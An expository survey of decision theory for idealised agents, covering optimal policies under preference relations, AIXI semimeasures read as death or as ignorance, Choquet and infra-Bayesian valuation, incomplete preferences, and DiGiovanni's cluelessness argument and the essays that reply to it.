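Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, start from preferences without assuming rewards. In their model, the Direct Preference Process, an agent acts for a fixed, finite number of steps and has preferences over probability distributions on complete histories. The model suits systems that learn from people's comparisons, such as language models whose trainers rank pairs of answers. A policy is optimal if, after every partial history that could occur, no other policy leads to a distribution that the agent prefers.

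Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that such a policy exists. In one counterexample, the environment randomly produces one of two observations after the agent's first action. While the result is uncertain, the agent wants to take a particular action as rarely as possible. Once it knows that the first of these observations has occurred, it wants to take that action as often as possible. The best plan at the start is therefore to avoid the action after that observation, but when the time comes, the agent prefers to take it.

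An axiom called consistency rules this out. If the agent weakly prefers A to B, it must still do so when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. Independence implies consistency, but consistency alone allows mixing to turn a strict preference into indifference. With consistency added, an optimal policy always exists, and one can find it by reasoning backwards. The procedure選 picks the best action for each prefix just before the last step, then the best action one step earlier given those choices, and so on back to the start. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after each possible observation never makes the whole plan worse.

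This argument does not use the Archimedean axiom, so it covers some preferences that no reward function can express, even one that depends on the entire history. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the agent treats any risk of some event as unacceptable. It ranks plans that are certain to avoid the event by expected utility, and ranks all other plans below these, ordered by how unlikely they make the event. In the second, the agent maximises one quantity and uses another only to break exact ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) provides axioms for this second kind of preference.

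The result depends on reasoning backwards from a last step, so it does not extend to infinite histories without further conditions. The agent that receives 1 − 1/t for claiming its reward at step t has a real-valued utility for every history and ranks lotteries over histories in a complete and Archimedean way, but it has no best policy. The agent that avoids an unacceptable risk over a finite number of steps has a best policy but no such utility function.

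## Treating the missing part of a history as ignorance

So far, every hypothesis about the environment has predicted an infinite history, but some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a prefix. Each hypothesis is a program that produces percepts in response to the agent's actions, and some programs produce a few percepts and then halt, or run forever without producing another. No algorithm can tell in general whether a program will keep producing percepts, so none can find and remove all the programs that stop, and AIXI has to include them.

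A hypothesis of this kind, combined with a policy, is a semimeasure ν. It gives each prefix x a probability ν(x), but the probabilities of the possible next steps may add up to less than ν(x). The difference is the semimeasure loss at x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over the possible next steps a. In a simple example from Wyeth and Hutter, the history is a sequence of binary digits, and every sequence of n digits has probability 2^(−n−1) if n is at least 1. The first digit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so half of the probability is missing from the start. No more goes missing after that.

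To maximise expected utility, an agent must decide how much utility to assign to the missing part of a history. That utility depends on whether the history ends there or continues in a way the hypothesis does not predict.

### If the history ends

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The outcomes then include finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure determines a unique probability distribution P over all these histories, which assigns probability L(x) to the history that ends exactly at x. The agent can then maximise expected utility in the ordinary way, but it needs a utility for each prefix as a completed outcome. The woman who moved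 to another city would need a utility for a life that ends after her first year there, as well as for each longer life that starts the same way.

If utility is a sum of rewards, the obvious choice is to value a finite history at the rewards received before it ended. This gives what theorists call the recursive value of a policy:

V = Σ wₜ · rₜ · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all prefixes x of every length t, rₜ is the last reward in x, and wₜ is the weight of rewards at step t. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent using this formula behaves as if death led to a state with a reward of 0 at every later step.

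As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent does. Suppose staying alive gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, with weights of 2^(−t). Survival is then worth 0.5 and immediate death 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, survival is worth −0.5 but death is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent who knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, in which a positive affine transformation has to apply to every outcome, because the shift here leaves out the finite histories. A designer can avoid the problem by giving death an explicit utility and shifting it along with the others.

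An agent that learns from experience also forms odd beliefs about death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are alike except that one has a 1/2 chance of killing it at each step and the other is safe. After surviving three steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of only 1/9. Nothing the agent experiences can raise that figure, because only its own death would be evidence for the dangerous environment. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step approaches zero as it survives, whatever the true chance is. But if AIXI always keeps away from a cliff, it may go on believing that a fall would kill it.

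Wyeth's essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* disputes the death reading. AIXI's hypotheses are about its percepts, not about the machine that runs it. If it expected something to destroy that machine, it might predict an endless history of blank percepts and useless actions. Conversely, programs tend to stop after prefixes that have a short description, such as a thousand identical percepts in a row, and many of these prefixes have nothing to do with danger. Wyeth finds it more natural to say that the program has stopped making predictions than that the agent has died.

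### If the history could continue in any way

On the ignorance reading, the history continues after the hypothesis stops predicting it, and the missing probability belongs to some unknown continuation. The hypothesis therefore gives only a lower limit on the probability of each event. A set of probability distributions can represent this belief, and the philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The credal set for a semimeasure ν, called its core, contains every probability distribution p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

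*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 28% and 70%. We can describe it with a semimeasure that gives heads 0.28 and tails 0.30, leaving 0.42 missing. The semimeasure's core contains exactly the distributions that put the chance of heads in that range. A bet worth 10 on heads and 4 on tails can then have any expected utility from 5.68 to 8.2, so the rule of choosing the bet with the highest expected utility doesn't always determine which bet to choose.

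The Choquet integral reduces the range to one number. For a non-negative utility function u, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where b runs from 0 upwards and ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to a utility of at least b. (If u can be negative, one can add a constant to make it non-negative, calculate the integral and subtract the constant again.) For an ordinary probability distribution, the formula gives the usual expected utility. For the bet on the coin, a utility of at least 4 is certain, and the lower limit on the probability of getting another 6 is 0.28. The integral is therefore

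4 · 1 + 6 · 0.28 = 5.68,

which is the bottom of the range. This is no accident. The Choquet integral for these semimeasures always equals the lowest expected utility over the core, as long as utility is bounded. An agent who ranks policies by it follows the maximin rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility.

Wyeth describes this as a game against Murphy, a character who tries to make the expected utility as low as possible. Murphy can put the missing probability at each prefix on any continuation of that prefix, but not on other histories. He will put it on the worst continuation or, if there is no worst one, on a continuation whose utility is arbitrarily close to the greatest lower bound. Let g(x) be the greatest lower bound on the utilities of the infinite histories that begin with x, which is the utility that x guarantees. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet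 integral of u equals the ordinary expected utility under P when each finite history x has utility g(x).

An agent that treats the missing part of a history as unknown is therefore equivalent to one that treats it as death and considers dying at x exactly as good as the worst way of living on.

### When the two readings agree

The guaranteed utility g(x) can only rise as a history unfolds, since each step rules out some continuations. One can therefore calculate the Choquet value by starting with what is guaranteed before anything happens and adding each later rise, multiplied by the probability of reaching it:

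∮ u dν = g(start) + Σ ν(x) · [g(x) − g(x⁻)],

where x⁻ is x without its last step.

Suppose the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, and utility is the weighted sum of the rewards received. The worst continuation of any prefix has a reward of 0 at every later step, so g(x) is the weighted sum so far. It starts at 0 and rises by wₜ · rₜ at step t. Putting this into the formula gives the recursive value. Wyeth and Hutter prove this equality for any finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0, provided the weights have a finite sum.

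Using the standard formula therefore doesn't commit an agent to the death reading. The agent may believe that the history can end, or that it will continue but might yield no more reward. The two readings can give different values if 0 is not a possible reward.

### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment in which the agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but the history has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

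A policy of always choosing action 1 loses no probability, and its value on either reading is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, it receives the reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). The recursive value is therefore

Σ 2^(−t) · 2 · 2^(−t) = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so on the death reading the agent should choose action 1.

For the Choquet value, suppose that 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. The worst that can follow a prefix is then a reward of 1 at every later step. The history stops after exactly t rewards with probability 2^(−t−1), where t may be 0. Those t rewards of 2 are worth 2 − 2 · 2^(−t), and an endless series of 1s after them is worth 2^(−t), which makes 2 − 2^(−t) in all. Summing over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives

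Σ 2^(−t−1) · (2 − 2^(−t)) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3.

Wyeth and Hutter note only that the Choquet value is higher than the recursive value, but their definitions give a Choquet value of 4/3. The other formula gives the same result. A utility of 1 is guaranteed at the start, and each reward of 2 raises the guarantee by 2^(−t), so the value is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent should therefore choose action 2.

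The pessimistic agent takes the risky action because it is pessimistic only about what happens after the prediction stops, and it is certain that rewards of at least 1 will keep coming. Subtracting 1 from every reward shows how each valuation responds to a change of scale.

| Valuation | Rewards 1 and 2: always action 1 | Rewards 1 and 2: always action 2 | Rewards 0 and 1: always action 1 | Rewards 0 and 1: always action 2 |
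|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Choquet | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The recursive value reverses the agent's preference, just as Martin and colleagues found with death. The Choquet value of each policy falls by exactly 1, so the order stays the same. But if we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, without changing the rewards from either action, the lowest possible reward becomes 0 and the Choquet value of always choosing action 2 falls to 2/3. The agent's choice then depends on whether it counts a reward it has never received as possible, which is a serious drawback if its list of outcomes may be incomplete.

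### Approximating values from below

The Choquet value also has an advantage in computability. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and converge to it. Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, is an example. If a program can also approach the number from above, it can calculate the number to any precision.

The probabilities that AIXI's mixture of hypotheses gives to sequences of percepts are lower semicomputable, because running more programs for longer can only raise our estimates of them. The semimeasure loss is generally not lower semicomputable, because it is the difference between the probability of a prefix and the total probability of its continuations, and our estimates of both can rise. A program that seems to have stopped may just need more time to produce its next percept. Suppose an agent assigns utility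 10 to ending at one particular prefix and 0 to everything else. Its expected utility is 10 times the loss at that prefix, so we may have to revise any estimate of it up or down.

The Choquet integral avoids this problem because it multiplies the probabilities of prefixes by increases in guaranteed utility, which are never negative. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a policy's Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the semimeasure and the utility function both are, and the utility function is also non-negative and continuous. The value of the best policy is then lower semicomputable too, since a program can calculate lower bounds for more and more policies and keep the highest. This doesn't identify the best policy, because a policy with a current bound of 0.6 may turn out to have a higher value than one with a bound of 0.7.

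Negative rewards alone can make the guarantee fail for utilities on the death reading. If we reverse the sign of a set of nonnegative rewards that includes 0, the recursive value can be approached from above, but typically not from below. The Choquet value of the same rewards remains lower semicomputable, but it differs from the recursive value because it assigns the lowest reward to every step after the prediction stops.

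More generally, the death reading lets an agent give a finite history any utility, whereas the Choquet integral gives it the utility of its worst continuation. Someone who thinks an early death is better than a life of torture, or worse than every possible life, has a utility function that the Choquet form cannot express. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't claim that every reasonable agent has a Choquet value. They also point out that lower semicomputability does not directly improve the best-known approximations to AIXI, which need only limit computability. (A number is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it, even if they go both up and down.) Lower semicomputability does help prove that one bounded version of AIXI converges to the ideal agent.

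### Infra-Bayesianism

Wyeth and Hutter arrived at credal sets by way of programs that stop, while Kosoy and her collaborators start with credal sets. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy present infra-Bayesianism as a solution to the problem that the true environment may not be among an agent's hypotheses. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why this is likely when there are other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may be outside the class itself, and if Alice uses one that is, Bob's assumption is false.

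In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set, which describes part of the environment and leaves the rest open. The agent values a policy under each hypothesis by its worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish two ways to combine hypotheses. Take a bet that is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One hypothesis puts the chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, and another says nothing about it. If the agent gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it averages their worst cases, so the bet is worth

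0.9 · 2.8 + 0.1 · 0 = 2.52.

If the agent has no basis for such probabilities, it values the bet by the worst case over both hypotheses, which is 0. This second kind of uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

A further difficulty is that learning can make the agent abandon its plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 10. If not, the agent bets on red or black and gets 10 if the bet is right. Before the draw, planning to bet on black is worth 10 · 60/90, or about 6.7, whatever the proportions. Planning to bet on red is worth only about 3.3 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. But if the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution in its credal set on that fact, the chance of black could be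 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by recording the expected payoff, under each distribution, from the possibilities that did not occur. If all 60 other balls are yellow, a bet on black now wins nothing, but the agent adds the 6.7 it had expected from yellow. If they are all black, the bet is worth 6.7 and there is nothing to add. Black is therefore still worth 6.7 in the worst case and red 3.3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that a possibility the agent has ruled out continues to affect its choices.

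Wyeth and Hutter's agent doesn't need this device. Murphy can assign the probability missing at a prefix only to continuations of that prefix, so what happens elsewhere doesn't affect the worst case there. A policy that is best at the start remains best later, except after histories with probability zero.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many results and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best available policy) was lower than that of standard learning agents. One would expect this of an agent designed for the worst case, and the result doesn't show that an agent should care about the worst case.

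### Whether to expect the worst

Wyeth accepts that the missing probability represents ignorance, but he sees "no obvious philosophical reason" to respond to ignorance with pessimism. In a joint paper, he and Hutter likewise say that interpreting semimeasures as credal sets does not by itself justify the maximin rule.

Kosoy defends the rule against the objection that nobody plans for the worst case of having a stroke in the next few seconds. She replies that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either, because one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is accurate. The agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. She also argues that pessimism needs weaker assumptions about the world than averaging does. An agent with limited computing power that averages over simple worlds that take little computation has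 to assume that its own world is one of them, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the world has some simple regularities that take little computation and that it can exploit.

Kosoy and Pathak's results give this defence some support. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms. Each arm has a credal set, which the agent does not know at first, and an adversary picks the distribution of results from the chosen arm's set. They measure the agent's regret against the best worst-case reward it could have secured if it had known the credal sets. For one class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they give an efficient algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The agent therefore learns what it can and remains pessimistic only about the adversary's choices.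 Slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP.

A reader of Wyeth's essay offers a more modest argument. An agent cannot steer events it cannot predict, so those events will probably turn out about as well as they would without the agent, and worse than events it controls. This is a reason to assign the unpredictable part of a history a lower value than the rest, but not its worst possible value.

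*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the maximin rule, makes a different complaint, which is that the rule is not even cautious. A maximin agent will stake 100 units of utility to win 101 on a coin that it knows to be fair, because the expected gain is 0.5. Offered 200 for heads against a loss of 100 for tails on the coin with a 28% to 70% chance of heads, it refuses, because the worst-case expectation is

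0.28 · 200 − 0.72 · 100 = −16.

It will take large risks as long as it knows the odds.

Kosoy and Pathak note that natural axioms on preferences imply the maximin rule. But those axioms cannot include independence in full. With the same coin, a bet worth 10 on heads has a value of 2.8, and one worth 10 on tails has a value of 3. Suppose the agent tosses a separate fair coin to decide which bet to take. Its chance of winning is then 1/2 whatever the bias of the first coin, so the mixture is worth 5, more than either bet. Independence requires the mixture to be no better than the tails bet. The agent violates this requirement even though it has a real-valued utility function and its ranking is complete and Archimedean.

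Wyeth and Hutter's agent satisfies independence if finite histories count as outcomes, because by their lemma it maximises the expected value of the fixed function g. If the fair coin comes first in the agent's history, Murphy can put the missing 0.42 on tails after one result and on heads after the other, so the mixture is worth 2.9, the average of 2.8 and 3.

One might compromise with the Hurwicz rule, which values an option at a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities. With equal weights, the tails bet is worth (3 + 7.2)/2 = 5.1 and the heads bet (2.8 + 7)/2 = 4.9, so an agent using this rule prefers the tails bet to a guaranteed 4, while a maximin agent takes the guaranteed 4. Kosoy answers that the maximin rule can reproduce the compromise if one changes the credal set. To do this, one averages each distribution in the set with the one most favourable to the tails bet,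 which gives tails a probability of 0.72. The chance of tails then runs from 0.51 to 0.72, so the tails bet has a worst-case value of 5.1 and a maximin agent also prefers it to the guaranteed 4.

This shows that the maximin rule is more flexible than it looks, but that is a weak argument for pessimism, because the optimism is now in the agent's beliefs. The new credal set also depends on which bet the agent likes best, so it no longer represents beliefs separately from values.

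Wyeth gives a technical reason why AIXI might behave like a Hurwicz agent without using a special rule. If a prefix has a short description, some short program behaves as expected until the prefix ends and then always produces the percept with the worst guaranteed utility. AIXI gives this program substantial weight because it is short. The argument requires the guaranteed utilities to be computable and independent of the agent's actions. If the best attainable utilities meet the same conditions, another short program produces the best continuation, and AIXI gives weight to both extremes.

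### Sharing out the missing probability

An agent can also remove the missing probability before it calculates utilities. Solomonoff normalisation does this by dividing the probability of each possible next step by the total for all of them. For the coin, this gives heads 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48, and tails about 0.52. In the perilous environment, the reward of 2 is certain after normalisation, so always choosing action 2 is worth 2, compared with 1 for always choosing action 1. The agent therefore ignores the danger, which makes sense only if the missing probability does not represent death.

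Wyeth thinks that normalisation is natural, if naive, for someone who regards the missing probability as merely unallocated. He cites a result that when an adversary chooses some of the digits in a sequence, the normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor can learn to predict certain other digits correctly, while the original version fails. Imprecise probability was designed for this kind of environment, so Wyeth takes the result as support for reading the missing probability as ignorance.

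But there is more than one way to normalise. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One gives heads probability 0.8 and tails 0.2, while the other gives each 0.1 and leaves 0.8 missing. If the agent combines the hypotheses and then normalises, heads gets probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. If it normalises each hypothesis first, heads gets (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to normalise, and of no way that would keep the probabilities lower semicomputable.

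The problem would not arise if every hypothesis were a proper probability distribution. Wyeth (2026) proves in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* that a limit-computable mixture of all computable probability distributions exists, contrary to a conjecture by Hutter and Muchnik. He proposes it as a reasonable alternative to Solomonoff's mixture for predicting sequences. If the weights add up to one, no probability is missing, so an agent using the mixture would need neither a utility for finite histories nor a rule for ignorance about how they continue. However, its approximations of the mixture's probabilities could fall as well as rise.

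## Sets of values and incomplete preferences

The maximin and Hurwicz rules turn a range of expected utilities into a single number. An agent can instead keep the whole range and leave some options unranked. For example, the patient who could not tell from her evidence which drug was better might prefer neither, and her preferences would then be incomplete.

### Gaps in preference

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. The traveller has no preference between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam when the chance of Cardiff is between 0.6 and 0.9. If she were indifferent at 0.75, raising the chance to 0.76 would make her prefer the lottery, but she still has no preference at 0.76, or at 0.85. Philosophers call such a gap in preferences insensitive to mild sweetening.

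No single utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give Bangkok the same utility as several lotteries that she ranks against one another. A set of functions can represent them if it contains every function that assigns 0 to Amsterdam, 1 to Cardiff and a value between 0.6 and 0.9 to Bangkok. She weakly prefers one option to another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. A 0.95 chance of Cardiff has a higher expected utility than Bangkok on every function, while a 0.75 chance has a higher expected utility on some and a lower one on others.

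In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that such a multi-utility representation exists for any agent who meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions other than completeness, with a suitable form of continuity. This form requires that if she weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, she also weakly prefers the first limit to the second. The set of functions is not unique, because adding weighted averages of its members doesn't change the preferences it represents. The two functions that put Bangkok at 0.6 and at 0.9 are enough to represent the traveller's preferences.

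A single utility function can still partly represent incomplete preferences. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), describes a "weak utility function", which gives one option a higher number than another whenever the agent prefers it, but may also do so when she has no preference between them. With finitely many outcomes, one can be built by listing the outcomes so that each comes after every outcome worse than it, and using their positions as utilities. A function that puts Bangkok at 0.7 and one that puts it at 0.8 are both weak utility functions for the traveller, but they rank Bangkok differently against the 0.75 lottery.

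### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

The traveller's gap may just be a fact about her tastes. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness forces such gaps on anyone with sufficiently far-reaching aims. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who care about everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

- **Normative.** To justify preferring act A to act B on impartial grounds, it is not enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. The altruist must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
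- **Conceptual.** If her grasp of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no basis for expecting her idealised self to value A more than B, less than B or equally. Any exact value or forced best guess would be arbitrary.
- **Empirical.** Our grasp of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that impartial altruism does not justify preferring any act to another. The altruist may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, so the conclusion does not imply that nothing matters.

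DiGiovanni also gives a formal model. The altruist lists the coarse outcomes she can describe and adds a catch-all for the rest. She divides each into more detailed versions and gives each version an exact value. Since she has no exact probabilities for the versions, she uses a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The expected value of a strategy under unawareness is the set of expected values these distributions give. This amounts to Jeffrey's averaging rule with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If a coarse outcome covers a good version worth 10 and a bad version worth −10, and the evidence puts the probability of the good version between 0.3 and 0.6, the outcome's expected value is the range from −4 to 2.

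DiGiovanni holds that the altruist's evidence and principles of reasoning support nothing narrower than this range, and that the range does not surround a true value she is trying to estimate. She could average over the range, but she would also have to justify the weights. He admits that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, but argues that nobody can draw the edge of a vague range exactly, whereas narrowing it to a point adds precision that her evidence does not support.

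His main example is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He sorts possible futures by whose values become permanent: those of a rogue AI, benevolent humans, malevolent humans or none of these. In one of his calculations, the work lowers the probability of the rogue AI by 0.02 and raises the other three probabilities by 0.01, 0.001 and 0.009. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the work changes expected value by

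−0.02 · 0.7 + 0.01 · 2 + 0.001 · (−0.2) + 0.009 · 0 = 0.0058.

If the future with benevolent humans is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni considers both values plausible, because "benevolent humans" covers both people who reflect carefully before settling the future and people too stubborn to do so. In other calculations he reverses the sign by changing how the work affects the probabilities.

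DiGiovanni argues that thinking of more possibilities may not shrink these ranges, because the ones we have thought of are a biased sample. We tend to notice those that interest us or the people we talk to. People in the past could also miss important possibilities. In an example he borrows from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, medieval altruists who wanted to improve the distant future might have spread Christianity by force, without any idea of what science would make possible.

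### Comparing options one valuation at a time

Suppose there are two plausible ways to value the coarse outcomes, one optimistic and one pessimistic. They give strategies A and B the expected values below. A+ is A with a bonus of 1, and A− is A with a penalty of 1.

| Strategy | Optimistic valuation | Pessimistic valuation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| A+ | 6 | −2 |
| A− | 4 | −4 |

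A is better than B by 3 on the optimistic valuation and worse by 2 on the pessimistic one, so the altruist prefers neither. The bonus doesn't change this, because A+ is still worse than B on the pessimistic valuation. With a bonus of 3, the altruist would prefer A, because it would be worth 8 on the optimistic valuation and 0 on the pessimistic one, which is more than B on both.

Two strategies can be comparable even when their ranges of value overlap. A is worth between −3 and 5 and A− between −4 and 4, but A is better by 1 on both valuations, so the altruist prefers it. She has to compare the strategies under each valuation separately, because the ranges do not show which value of A goes with which value of A−.

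She may also be able to compare A and B without learning the exact value of either. Suppose her set contains mixtures of the two valuations, with weight w on the optimistic one. Then A is worth 8w − 3 and B is worth 3w − 1, so A is better when w is above 0.4. If she could rule out every weight of 0.4 or less, she would prefer A.

DiGiovanni compares strategies in the manner of the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some available alternative has a higher expected value under every member of the set. The altruist may choose either A or B, but not A− if A is available. (A maximin agent would have to choose B, whose worst value is higher.)

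The rule also complicates comparisons with doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and strategy D is worth 1 on both valuations. D, unlike A, is better than doing nothing on both valuations, but the altruist still has no preference between D and A because A is worth 5 on the optimistic valuation.

### Whether action requires a precise value

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected replies to DiGiovanni's argument. The forum serves effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the accompanying competition drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton. They awarded three prizes but withheld another, worth up to $50,000, because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

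One common reply to DiGiovanni is that everyone has to choose something, and so ends up acting on some exact valuation. He answers that having to choose between A and B doesn't give the altruist an impartial reason to choose either. She might decide on other grounds, or pick at random. Her choices also don't have to fit any one valuation. On Monday the traveller might choose Bangkok over a 0.85 chance of Cardiff, and on Tuesday he might choose a 0.65 chance of Cardiff over Bangkok. No single utility for Bangkok is consistent with both choices.

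Michael Dickens argues that unawareness is a problem for everybody. Someone about to eat a sandwich cannot rule out that it will kill her in some way she has never thought of. DiGiovanni points out that she understands the relevant mechanisms and has eaten many harmless sandwiches. Dickens objects that she cannot understand a mechanism she is unaware of, so she has only her past experience to rely on, and it never matches a new case exactly. He sees a continuum from dice through political forecasts to the far future. Skilled forecasters beat chance on political questions even though they cannot list every possibility. He finds no point on the continuum where a best guess stops being worth acting on.

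DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. In terms of the example above, every plausible weight is well above 0.4 for eating a sandwich, while for the far future some are above and some below. The same rule therefore covers both cases. But someone still has to judge how wide the set is, and Dickens can fairly ask why that judgement deserves more trust than a best guess about the values themselves.

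Dickens also thinks that unknown considerations cancel out in expectation. If someone hides two piles of heavy objects and asks which weighs more, his expected difference in weight is zero, although he would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same. DiGiovanni distinguishes having no reasons from having conflicting reasons of unclear strength. Suppose the altruist discovers a new drawback to her plan. There may be more drawbacks like it, or she may now have found the worst one. Even if the unknown considerations cancelled out before the discovery, it would be a coincidence if they still did.

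She could respond by moving from zero to another exact number. To work out which number, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this drawback under each possibility for what the undiscovered considerations are. Schipper's rules for repeated draws do not help here, because the ideas that occur to someone are not much like draws from an urn.

### Whether the standard of justification is too high

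Another entrant rejects the normative premise with an analogy. A weak chess player has no idea which move a grandmaster would choose, but she can still have a good reason to make a move, such as defending her king. The altruist can likewise act on the best evidence she has, without asking what an idealised self would think.

DiGiovanni replies that an agent needs only some reason to expect that the ideal answer would favour her choice, and need not know the answer itself. The chess player probably meets this standard. Defending the king has worked in millions of games, so she can expect it to correlate with good play even if she cannot calculate the consequences. The altruist has no comparable record of how her actions affect the whole future. DiGiovanni accepts that she has some reasons to donate, such as the lives a donation will save this year, but denies that they favour donating on balance.

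The winning essay, Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), uses the argument's own standard to challenge it. In its example, a claim X is so obscure that the altruist's credal set includes probabilities for it below 0.01 and above 0.99. She can bet on X, which saves 100 lives if X is true, bet against X, which saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. The bet on X saves only half a life in expectation if X has probability 0.005, and so does the bet against X if X has probability 0.995. By DiGiovanni's standard, she therefore cannot justify preferring either bet to saving one life for certain. Yet no distribution in the set makes the certain option the best of the three, and Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose it.

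If she has a fair coin, she can bet on X after heads and against X after tails, which saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X. Under every distribution, this plan is better than saving one life for certain, so she can justify preferring it. More generally, with finitely many acts and a closed, convex credal set, if an act is not best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other acts is better than it under all of them. DiGiovanni's conclusion that no act is ever justifiably preferable to another is therefore too strong.

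How much this guides her depends on whether she can recognise such acts. Thornley proposed comparing an act with its close neighbours. Donating $5 to a charity seems unlikely to be better than both donating $4.99 and donating $5.01, so he concluded that some mixture must beat it. A commenter noted that $5 might tie with its neighbours, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. For example, saving 50 lives for certain is never better than both of the bets on X, but it ties with them if X has probability 1/2, and no mixture of the bets beats it.

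Thornley advises choosing an act that is uniquely best under some distribution in the set. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton considers this "a very thin form of support", because the same act may be terrible under another distribution. Clifton also dislikes the preference for tossing the coin. If the coin lands heads, the altruist holds the bet on X, which she does not prefer to the certain life, so she no longer has a reason to carry out the plan.

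### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding criticizes the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). Under this rule, if A is much better than B under every distribution in her set except one, and slightly worse under that one, the altruist has no preference. If she then drops that distribution from the set, she fully prefers A. Vinding thinks this change is too abrupt, especially since the boundary of the set is vague.

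He suggests that preference comes in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A's range has midpoint 1 and half-width 4, and B's has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 1.5, so A is better than B to the degree

(1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1.5) ≈ 0.09.

On this measure, A is better than A− only to degree 1/8, even though A is better on both valuations. The measure therefore needs a separate clause for options that are better on every valuation.

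Clifton objects that the measure violates independence. Vinding gives an example in the discussion of his essay. Suppose acts A and B have the expected values below under four distributions, and a background event that neither act affects adds the values in the third row to both.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
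| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

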